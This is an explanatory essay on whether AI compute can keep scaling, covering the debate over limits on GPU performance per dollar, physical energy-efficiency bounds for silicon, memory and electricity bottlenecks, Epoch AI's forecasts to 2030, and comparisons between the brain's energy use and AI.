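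Taken literally, though, the claim is wrong. Epoch AI compares chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. On this measure, the older A100 in late 2023 had 0.65 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Nvidia's GB200, which began selling in volume in late 2024, has 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the GB300, which followed in 2025, has 2.33 times. Performance per dollar therefore improved 3.6-fold from the A100 to the GB300.

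His claim does better if it means that the gains now come from features that can't be repeated. Halving the length of a number usually doubles a chip's speed. As Del Sozzo and colleagues note, the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, is an exception. It does 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, three times as many. A job that can use 4-bit numbers gets the full benefit. For a job that needs 8 bits, the GB300's score falls to about 1.5, so it is worse value than the GB200 it followed, at least for pure arithmetic. (It does have more memory.)

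Energy efficiency follows the same pattern. An H100 draws 700 watts and a B300 about 1,100. On 8-bit numbers, the H100 performs 2.8 trillion operations a second per watt and the B300 4.1 trillion, a gain of 45% in three years, or 13% a year. The best GPUs improved by an average of 55% a year between 2007 and 2025 on 16-bit numbers, but that average includes a large jump in 2017, when Nvidia added circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. When the B300 uses 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't exploit, its advantage grows from 1.45-fold to 4.5-fold. Most of the headline improvement therefore came from shorter numbers, which Dettmers considers nearly used up as a source of gains.

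Dettmers accepts that memory could still improve and that joining smaller pieces could make chips cheaper, "but that is it". The weak point in his argument is that the industry has kept finding new one-off features. With Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, Nvidia started joining two large pieces of silicon into one GPU, because a single piece was close to the largest that chip-making machines can print. None of these steps can go on forever, but we can't tell how many are left from the ones already taken.

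Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, was due in 2026. Future Timeline (2026) reported in February that Nvidia expected Rubin to cut the cost of a token about tenfold compared with Blackwell. That was Nvidia's own target, and it does not mean that Rubin does ten times as much arithmetic per dollar, because the cost of a token also depends on memory, networking and software.

Shipments of Google's TPU, the main rival to Nvidia's GPUs, give a firmer indication for 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, so the average chip shipped was about 20% more powerful than in the second quarter, as Google moved to newer designs.

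Google's chips also show that the price of computing depends on profit margins as well as physics. The TPU v6e scores 5.88 on Epoch AI's measure, two and a half times the GB300's score. This is partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays to have its chips made, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Competition could lower Nvidia's prices even if chips stopped improving.

### Fu's reply: the chips are mostly idle

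Dan Fu answered Dettmers a week after the essay appeared. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and runs the team at Together AI that writes kernels, the small programs that tell a GPU how to do each calculation. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) sets out his case. State-of-the-art training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together, and training with 4-bit numbers, could recover much of the unused capacity. He also argues that the models of late 2025 did not yet reflect what the newest hardware could do, because developers had trained them on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had barely come into use.

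His figure for training leaves less room for improvement than it seems to. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computing by five, but no real job reaches 100%. Reaching 40% would double it. Frontier training runs double in size about every five months, so even doubling utilisation with better kernels would equal less than half a year of growth, and developers could do it only once.

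Inference seems to offer more, but the 70-billion-weight model is a reason for caution. Its circuits were idle because memory couldn't supply data fast enough, which supports Dettmers's point. Good software can group users better or reduce the data the model reads, but it can't make the memory faster. In their January debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data between memory and processor, while Fu stressed how much performance developers still leave unused, and both can be true of the same chip.

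Later evidence suggests that Fu was right that there was room for improvement. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic speed of the installed chips had grown only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 must come from better software, memory and connections between chips. Some software gains come quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked how fast various chips ran the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 and found significant improvements within weeks of its release.

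Other losses come from untested hardware. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, describes supporting a huge training run at Microsoft. Developers wanted the newest GPUs for such runs, so they used some of the first off the production line, which nobody had properly tested. Lockwood concludes that runs on this scale weren't worth the trouble.

Fu's point about old hardware has held up best. Blackwell chips did not account for most spending until the second quarter of 2025, so few of the models Dettmers was judging could have used them. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 20% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, it could repeat GPT-6 Astra's entire training run in about five weeks.

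The one-year version of Dettmers's forecast has failed. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that frontier training runs were growing fivefold a year, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. The two-year version runs until December 2027. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so builders are planning for growth up to that deadline.

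He was right, however, that costs would rise exponentially. He underestimated how long companies would be able and willing to pay them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### How far physics allows chips to improve

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

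minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 at full speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation. At about a third of full speed, which is good for a real workload, it uses roughly 2 × 10⁻¹² joules. That is 700 million times Landauer's minimum, which makes it look as if chips could still become far more efficient.

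But this compares a whole arithmetic operation with the erasure of a single bit. Even a simple multiplication switches dozens of transistors, and a practical chip needs many more to control the work. Each switch also needs far more than the minimum energy, because heat would otherwise keep flipping bits at random. Landauer's bound also leaves out the energy needed to charge the wires every time they carry a signal.

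Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, took these costs into account. CMOS is the ordinary silicon technology in nearly all of today's chips. They added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire stores per volt. They estimated the range an ideally efficient chip might reach for each term. An operation on 4-bit numbers, for example, would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and each switch would take between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The voltage might fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. With every term at the middle of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so even transistors that used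 no energy would save only half the total.

They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule at full speed, so ordinary silicon can improve about 207-fold. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, which gives a range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

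Even this estimate may be generous, because it assumes that the wires inside the arithmetic unit are typical of the whole chip. Ho and colleagues put the energy of a 16-bit operation in a modern chip at about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the energy of reading one bit from a separate memory chip at about 5 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic. Even a chip with perfectly efficient arithmetic would need a lot of energy if it had to access memory often.

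In 2024 Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of GPUs had improved by about 28% a year since 2010. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take 22 years. At the 13% annual improvement between the H100 and the B300, it would take more than 40. So Dettmers's claim that digital computers are close to a physical limit doesn't hold for the energy used in arithmetic. But if training runs kept growing fivefold a year and better efficiency had to supply all the growth, the 207-fold gain would cover only a little over three years.

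The limit also does not cover some proposed designs, such as reversible computers. Ordinary chips lose the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. A reversible computer would recover most of that energy and avoid erasing bits. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), there is no known fundamental minimum for the energy such a machine would use.

 

The 2012 Piledriver processor used a related technique in its clock circuit and saved 24% of its energy. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because they are very hard to build in ordinary silicon.

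For now, energy is a small part of what a chip costs its owner. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it at full power for five years at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $3,000. If chips became much cheaper, electricity would become the larger cost, and the limit on efficiency would then set a minimum price for computing.

### Memory, packaging and money

In 2025 manufacturers could print the silicon for more AI chips than they could finish. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that mounts the processor and its stacks of memory close together on a shared base. Memory therefore limits how many chips manufacturers can finish, as well as how fast each one works.

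The memory shortage has since got worse. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that the shortage had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. The agency thinks bottlenecks like this have made the fastest scenarios for the next few years less likely. In October, SemiAnalysis counted $1.3 trillion in data-centre leases signed since January and warned that chips could become the main shortage.

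Nothing in physics prevents companies from building more memory factories, so limited memory supply is an engineering problem that mainly causes delay. It has not yet stopped growth. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023.

Funding is plentiful for now. According to the IEA, capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was on course to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. But data centres have become too expensive for the companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building increasingly depends on whether investors expect AI to be profitable.

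### The forecast for 2030

In 2024, when the largest training runs were around 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI asked whether they could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, about 5,000 times larger. It examined four constraints and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
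|---|---|---|
| Electricity, single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, linked sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the run | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last constraint exists because a network must process each batch of data layer by layer and finish it before learning from the next. Every batch therefore takes some minimum time, however many chips share the work. Larger batches help up to a point, after which extra examples add little. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, then chips.

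Training compute has so far kept pace with the forecast. Fourfold growth from mid-2024 would have led to a training run of about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶. Given the margin of error on that estimate, training compute could be up to a year ahead of the forecast or behind it.

To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest training run would have to grow about 210-fold from Astra's, or 3.5-fold a year. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will grow about 50-fold in that time, so the largest run would need about four times as large a share of the world's chips as Astra did. That looks possible. At 20% utilisation, Astra's run would have needed about 540,000 H100s for 100 days. This is less than 3% of the more than 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI's sales figures imply companies bought between 2023 and 2025.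 The forecast assumed that a single developer could get 10% to 40% of the supply.

The cost depends heavily on whether Dettmers is right about chips. At the GB200's performance per dollar, the chips for Astra's run would have cost about $8 billion. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the chips for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $300 billion at the end of 2030. If it stops improving, they would cost about $1.7 trillion. Training for nine months instead of 100 days would cut either figure by nearly two thirds, and the owner could use the chips for other work afterwards. The richest companies could afford the lower figure at their present rate of spending, but the higher one would probably still require several of them to pool their money.

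## Can enough electricity be supplied?

A company that can afford the chips also needs enough electricity to run them, and experts disagree about how hard that is to get. In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before chips did. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing. But a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* argued that power was "less of a bottleneck than you think".

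### From FLOP to gigawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly what a million American homes draw, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the energy that a gigawatt delivers in an hour. To estimate the energy of a training run, divide its FLOP by the speed of one chip, then multiply by the power that chip draws. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H100:

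chip time = 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

energy at the chips = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds × 700 watts = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 49 GWh

energy for the whole site = 49 GWh ÷ 0.4 ≈ 120 GWh

The inputs to this calculation are assumptions. It assumes that every chip draws its rated maximum of 700 watts throughout, and that the chips run at 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the electricity industry, gives 30% to 40% as the typical range. At the 20% utilisation that Dan Fu cites for some large runs, the site would need about 240 GWh.

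The last step assumes that chips draw 40% of the site's power. Epoch AI derived that share from Nvidia's newer GB200 systems at peak load. Including the rest of each server multiplies the chips' power by 1.53, networking and other computing equipment by a further 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by another 1.4, so the site draws 2.44 watts for every watt the chips draw.

An American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky, so 120 GWh would supply about 11,500 households for a year. Spread over 100 days, the run would need about 29,000 chips and a steady 50 megawatts (MW). On the same assumptions, GPT-6 Astra's run would have used about 1,140 GWh and drawn 480 MW for 100 days, though newer chips would have needed less electricity.

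### Why power grows although chips improve

A more efficient chip does more arithmetic with each joule, and a longer run spreads the same energy over more days. Both reduce the power a run needs, but computing has grown faster than the two combined:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

If computing grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency by 40% and run length by 15%, the power needed grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold a year. It has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, partly because run length was growing faster. Run length can't keep growing that fast for long. Many frontier runs already last about 100 days, and EPRI cites an estimate that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would be out of date before it finished. Most developers want to finish much sooner.

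Growth at the largest AI data centres is roughly consistent with the assumed 40% annual gain in efficiency. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By its count, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates equal annual growth of 2.3-fold in power and 3.3-fold in computing, which implies that computing per watt rose by about 43% a year. The comparison is rough because the two records may not come from the same sites.

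In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI used this formula to forecast how much power the largest AI training runs would need up to 2030. They assumed that each year computing would keep growing about 4.2-fold, efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% and runs would lengthen by 10% to 20%. They started from about 100 MW in early 2025 and drew many random combinations of values from these ranges. They forecast that the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

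The forecast does not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much power, an important gap that Epoch AI points out. The three inputs also affect one another. If developers can't make runs longer, they may accept slower growth in computing instead of building larger sites. They may also use more efficient chips to train a bigger model on the same power.

The forecast is also very sensitive to how fast chips improve. Epoch AI thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. On H100s, it would need 2,000 times the energy in the worked example, or about 50 GW for 200 days. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, the power needed in 2030 falls to 3.4 GW. If it improves by 13% a year, the rate between the H100 and the B300 on 8-bit numbers, the power needed falls to 19 GW, before any saving from using shorter numbers. If Dettmers is right that chips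 have almost stopped improving, electricity becomes a much harder problem too.

As of November 2026, the largest AI data center by power is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by mid-2028. But the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW by then. Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, so a larger one could still appear, but it would have to be built very quickly.

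The low end of the 2030 forecast, 4 GW, looks within reach of a single campus. Fairwater would draw about 2.7 GW including cooling, and a 4 GW site would draw about 50% more. Nobody has started building a single site close to the high end, 16 GW.

### Electricity for using AI

Final training runs use a small share of data centres' electricity. The IEA estimates that data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each equal to 1,000 GWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Even if Astra's run used 1.1 TWh, that would be less than 0.25% of the total. Much of the total is not used for AI, but the consumption of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the power used for AI was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference.

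The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple between 2025 and 2030. The projected total is modest on a world scale.

The IEA also finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, which makes it less obvious why demand should rise at all. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

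But people are giving models much bigger tasks. An AI agent that plans its work, uses other software and checks the results may run the model many times before it finishes. The IEA says that agents, long reasoning and video can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), shows a few tenths of a watt-hour for a text query and around 50 watt-hours for an agent's task. Nearly 500 chatbot messages a day, or six agent tasks, would add 1% to an American household's electricity use.

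If energy efficiency improved tenfold each year, a task that now uses a hundred times as much energy as a text query would in two years use only as much as a text query does today. But by then people will probably be asking for something harder. In 2025, AI-focused sites used 50% more electricity while the energy per task fell tenfold. Taken at face value, those figures mean that AI did about 15 times as much work as in 2024. Cheaper computing has so far led people to use more of it, so efficiency alone probably won't remove the need for new power stations.

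### Waiting for a connection

The strongest evidence that electricity limits AI is the time it takes to connect to the grid. In the United States, a request to connect 200 MW or more takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025). The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer that applied on the day it broke ground could therefore finish building more than two and a half years before its request was processed.

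Equipment is slow to arrive as well. Data centres need transformers (the devices that change voltage, not the neural networks), which take two to three years to deliver. Gas turbines can take about five years, and the IEA reports that orders for them jumped by 70% in 2025, so a company that wants to avoid the grid by generating its own power also faces a long wait.

Some grids are also short of generating capacity. PJM runs the largest American grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it could not buy enough future capacity to meet expected demand, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. The article describes arguments over gas, nuclear and solar power as a distraction from the more basic problem of delivering power where people need it.

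These shortages are real, but smaller than the project lists suggest. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW and that only half of those will reach their planned power, so the industry will use about a quarter of the power in its plans. Grid operators still have to study each request, so projects that will never be built can delay the rest.

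Local opposition has become another obstacle. According to a count cited by the IEA, it blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Opponents complain about electricity bills and harm to the local environment.

The evidence for these complaints is stronger on pollution than on bills. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked near the Colossus 1 data centre after its owner installed gas turbines. Ostrovsky reports that between 2020 and 2025 electricity prices often rose less in states with many data centres than the national average. But in early 2026 wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to the building of data centres.

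Opposition can end a project, and developers seldom build far from where people live. Kauf's slides cover 21 large AI sites that American developers are now building, and 19 of them are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. But opposition would limit AI as a whole only if developers ran out of places willing to accept them, both in the United States and abroad.

### What developers can afford to pay

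An H100's own electricity adds little to its cost, and the bill stays small even when it covers the rest of the site. Take a chip that draws one kilowatt, with enough power for its share of the site, running without a break at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour:

1 kW ÷ 0.4 × 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $1,750 a year

Epoch AI puts the price of a rack of 72 GB200 chips at about $3 million, or about $42,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. If the price of electricity doubled, running each chip and its share of the rack would cost another $1,750 a year, which the owner would almost certainly pay.

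Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running a whole data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, that the average load is 71% and that cooling and losses add 14%, which implies an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Even if electricity cost three times as much, the site's annual cost would rise by only 14%.

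So high prices won't stop the largest developers. But they can't buy a turbine that no factory has made yet, and offering to pay triple doesn't necessarily move an application to the front of the queue. They can instead pay for awkward and expensive ways to bypass the grid.

### Gas on site, and a few hours off

The most common workaround is to burn gas on site. Ostrovsky points to xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, but few projects have moved that fast. Developers in the United States have planned about 47 GW of on-site gas, according to Kauf's slides, but the IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

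A data centre's load is hard for on-site turbines to follow. Thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, so demand can repeatedly swing by more than half of the centre's rated capacity within a second. Developers also need spare turbines in case one breaks down. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves. Batteries can absorb the fastest swings, and the agency thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

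All this makes on-site power expensive, but a developer can tolerate that when electricity is 7% of its costs. The shortage of turbines is more serious, because oversized plants need even more of them. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily a faster way to power data centres at scale.

Data centres could also use the existing grid better. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest evenings of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. If data centres partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, American grids could supply another 76 GW without new power stations. A developer would lose the equivalent of about 22 hours of computing a year but gain access to power years earlier, which seems well worth it. Ostrovsky cautions that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and the technical proposals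 are at an early stage.

### Training one model at many sites

The largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, less than the largest training run may need in 2030. But a run's chips don't all have to be in one place. Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10 GW run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A ring of optical fibre 4,800 kilometres long would connect them.

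Each site would keep a full copy of the model and process its own share of every batch of data. It would calculate how to adjust each weight, then exchange results with the other sites so that they all make the same update. Training could slow down if the chips have to wait for these exchanges. In Epoch AI's example, the model has 72 trillion weights and a batch takes about five seconds to process, so an exchange that takes a quarter of a second would add at most 5% to the training time.

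Light in a fibre takes about 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometres. Sending the data takes longer. At 16 bits for each weight and 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second:

time for one exchange = 0.024 + (72 × 10¹² × 16) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.22 seconds

That just fits. The connection between the data centres would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A 100-day training run would take at most five days longer.

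Companies have already split smaller training runs across sites. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Nobody has announced a run on the scale of Epoch AI's example. Splitting a run also has considerable drawbacks, since every link can fail, each state has its own permits, and a future training method might need far more communication than today's. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find the power. If they can't, they could split a run across many sites of a few hundred megawatts, which are much easier to find than one 10 GW site.

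### Why the IEA and Epoch AI sound different

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* emphasises that physical bottlenecks are limiting how fast data centres can expand in the near term. Epoch AI calls securing power a major challenge but thinks it is unlikely to slow AI scaling significantly. Ostrovsky says American supply will "probably" keep up with demand.

Ostrovsky and the IEA disagree partly over how much electricity data centres will use. Ostrovsky says AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. At an average load of 71%, they would use about 620 TWh a year, nearly two thirds of what the IEA projects for all data centres worldwide, so the two can't both be right about 2030. The IEA has kept its central projection close to last year's despite the surge in investment, because it expects shortages of grid connections,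 electrical equipment and memory chips to limit growth.

The IEA is also answering a different question from whether frontier training can continue. It has to estimate what thousands of data centres will consume, including those whose owners can't get a grid connection. Frontier training depends on a handful of very rich companies, each of which needs a few gigawatts and can outbid almost anyone. A shortage could hold back the industry as a whole while barely affecting its largest training runs. It would do more to limit how many people could use the resulting models and to raise the price of using them.

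So far, the evidence supports Epoch AI's view of the largest sites. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI expected the biggest training run to need 1 to 2 GW by 2028. New Carlisle already has a gigawatt of computing equipment, though its owner may not use all of it for one run. The IEA's caution is more persuasive for total consumption, because hundreds of projects compete for the same turbines and grid connections. But even the IEA expects only a delay, because it thinks investment will ease the bottlenecks and growth could speed up after 2030.

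None of these obstacles requires a new idea about intelligence. Engineers know how to build turbines, transformers and power lines, and governments know how to shorten a queue, even if they are slow to do it. By the definitions used here, electricity supply is an engineering problem with a large political component.

The power needed for training can't keep growing at this rate, however. The United States has about 1,300 GW of generating capacity. If a training run needed 10 GW in 2030 and the requirement then grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach that total by about 2036. Well before then, developers will have to get more computing from each unit of energy or accept slower growth in computing. This limit would prevent general AI only if general AI needs far more computing than the power available by then can support.

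## What the brain's 20 watts shows

The human brain, a general intelligence, runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 draws 35 times as much. Many people take this as the best evidence that present AI lacks something basic. Precup (2024), in *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar point about experience. She counts 640 muscle activations a second over a hundred years, or about 2 trillion actions (her slide has 20 trillion). She asks how anyone can learn to act in a huge, partly hidden world from so few actions, on around 2,000 calories a day, and answers that it takes very good representations and very efficient learning algorithms. If she is right, AI that needs a power station may be using the wrong method, which more chips won't fix.

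### An upbringing and a training run

In its first 20 years a brain uses:

20 watts × 20 years × 8,760 hours a year ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s uses about 120 GWh, or 34,000 times as much energy as a 20-watt brain uses in 20 years. On the same assumptions, GPT-6 Astra's run used over 300,000 times as much as the brain.

But a developer can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can buy, whereas an upbringing produces only one adult. Once 34,000 copies are doing the work of 34,000 people, the training energy falls to 3.5 MWh per worker, and popular chatbots have far more than 34,000 users. Copies can share the energy used for training only when they all need the same knowledge. If Patel is right that workers are valuable for what they pick up on the job, each copy needs further training of its own, and the energy for that training can't be divided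 among the others.

The brain also had a head start from evolution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates of the computing needed to train a human-level AI depend on how much of that history is counted, and run from about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on one human lifetime, to about 10⁵⁰, based on all the animals in evolutionary history. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), who cite these estimates in their forecasting contest entry *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, prefer the lifetime figure because the human genome holds only billions of bits, many of them repetitive, and could hardly store the results of 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

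The genome can't store a trained network, since the brain's synapses (the connections between its neurons) hold perhaps 10¹⁵ bits, far more than the genome can. But it could store a very good learning method, and even a short method can take a long time to find. The program that trains a language model is also short, and companies use many times as much computing on experiments as on the final training run. Evolution is more like those experiments than like pretraining, so a fair comparison would count evolution on the brain's side and the experiments on the model's.

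People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on LessWrong, estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words in 64 years, while GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion and still fell well short of human performance. Measured in bits, though, people take in more. Cannell puts a lifetime of sensory experience at around 10¹⁵ bits, a thousand times GPT-3's training text, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 5 × 10¹⁶ for thirty years. But those bits can't explain much of the gap in language, because most of them come through the eyes, and people born blind still learn to talk and reason. The gap in language looks real, and it is better evidence of a missing idea than the gap in energy is.

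### Energy per finished task

Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, so we can infer little about its efficiency from them until we know how much it gets done. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) points out that chatbots have made it possible to compare people and machines directly, because both now produce language.

On one H100, the model with 70 billion weights produces about 48 tokens a second for each user, or 950 a second for 20 users at once. With its share of the site's other equipment and cooling, the chip draws about 1,750 watts, or 1.8 joules per token and roughly 2.5 per word. The brain of someone talking at 150 words a minute uses 8 joules per word. The chip therefore uses less energy per word, though that makes it more efficient only if its words are as good.

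Energy per finished task is a better test. By the IEA's figures, an AI agent uses around 50 watt-hours on a task, enough to run a brain for two and a half hours. If a person would need a whole day for the same task, the agent uses less energy than the person's brain. If the agent gets it wrong and someone has to redo it, the agent's energy was wasted. So the brain's advantage depends heavily on the task, and it is largest where models are unreliable or can't do the work at all.

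### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything a brain can do. This is easier than finding the minimum, because showing that a number is enough doesn't require showing that a smaller one would fail.

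He puts most weight on a method that starts with the signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike to its synapses:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second ≈ 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks this range probably covers learning and the brain's slower chemical signals as well. His other methods give a wider spread:

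| Starting point | How it leads to an estimate | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | Count them and model the effect of each | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| The retina | Scale up from software that does part of its job | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| The visual cortex | Scale up from networks that classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Traffic within the brain | Compare it with traffic in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
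| The brain's 20 watts | Divide by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit | Ceiling of 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. He stresses that the science is far from settled, and he calls some of his inputs for the visual cortex "very made-up".

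Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. They start from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ and multiply by 1,000 because real neurons are complicated: in one experiment, researchers needed a network of about 1,000 artificial units to predict the behaviour of a single neuron. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and, they argue, also computes something each time it stays silent. They compare counting only the spikes to estimating the size of a file by counting only the 1s.

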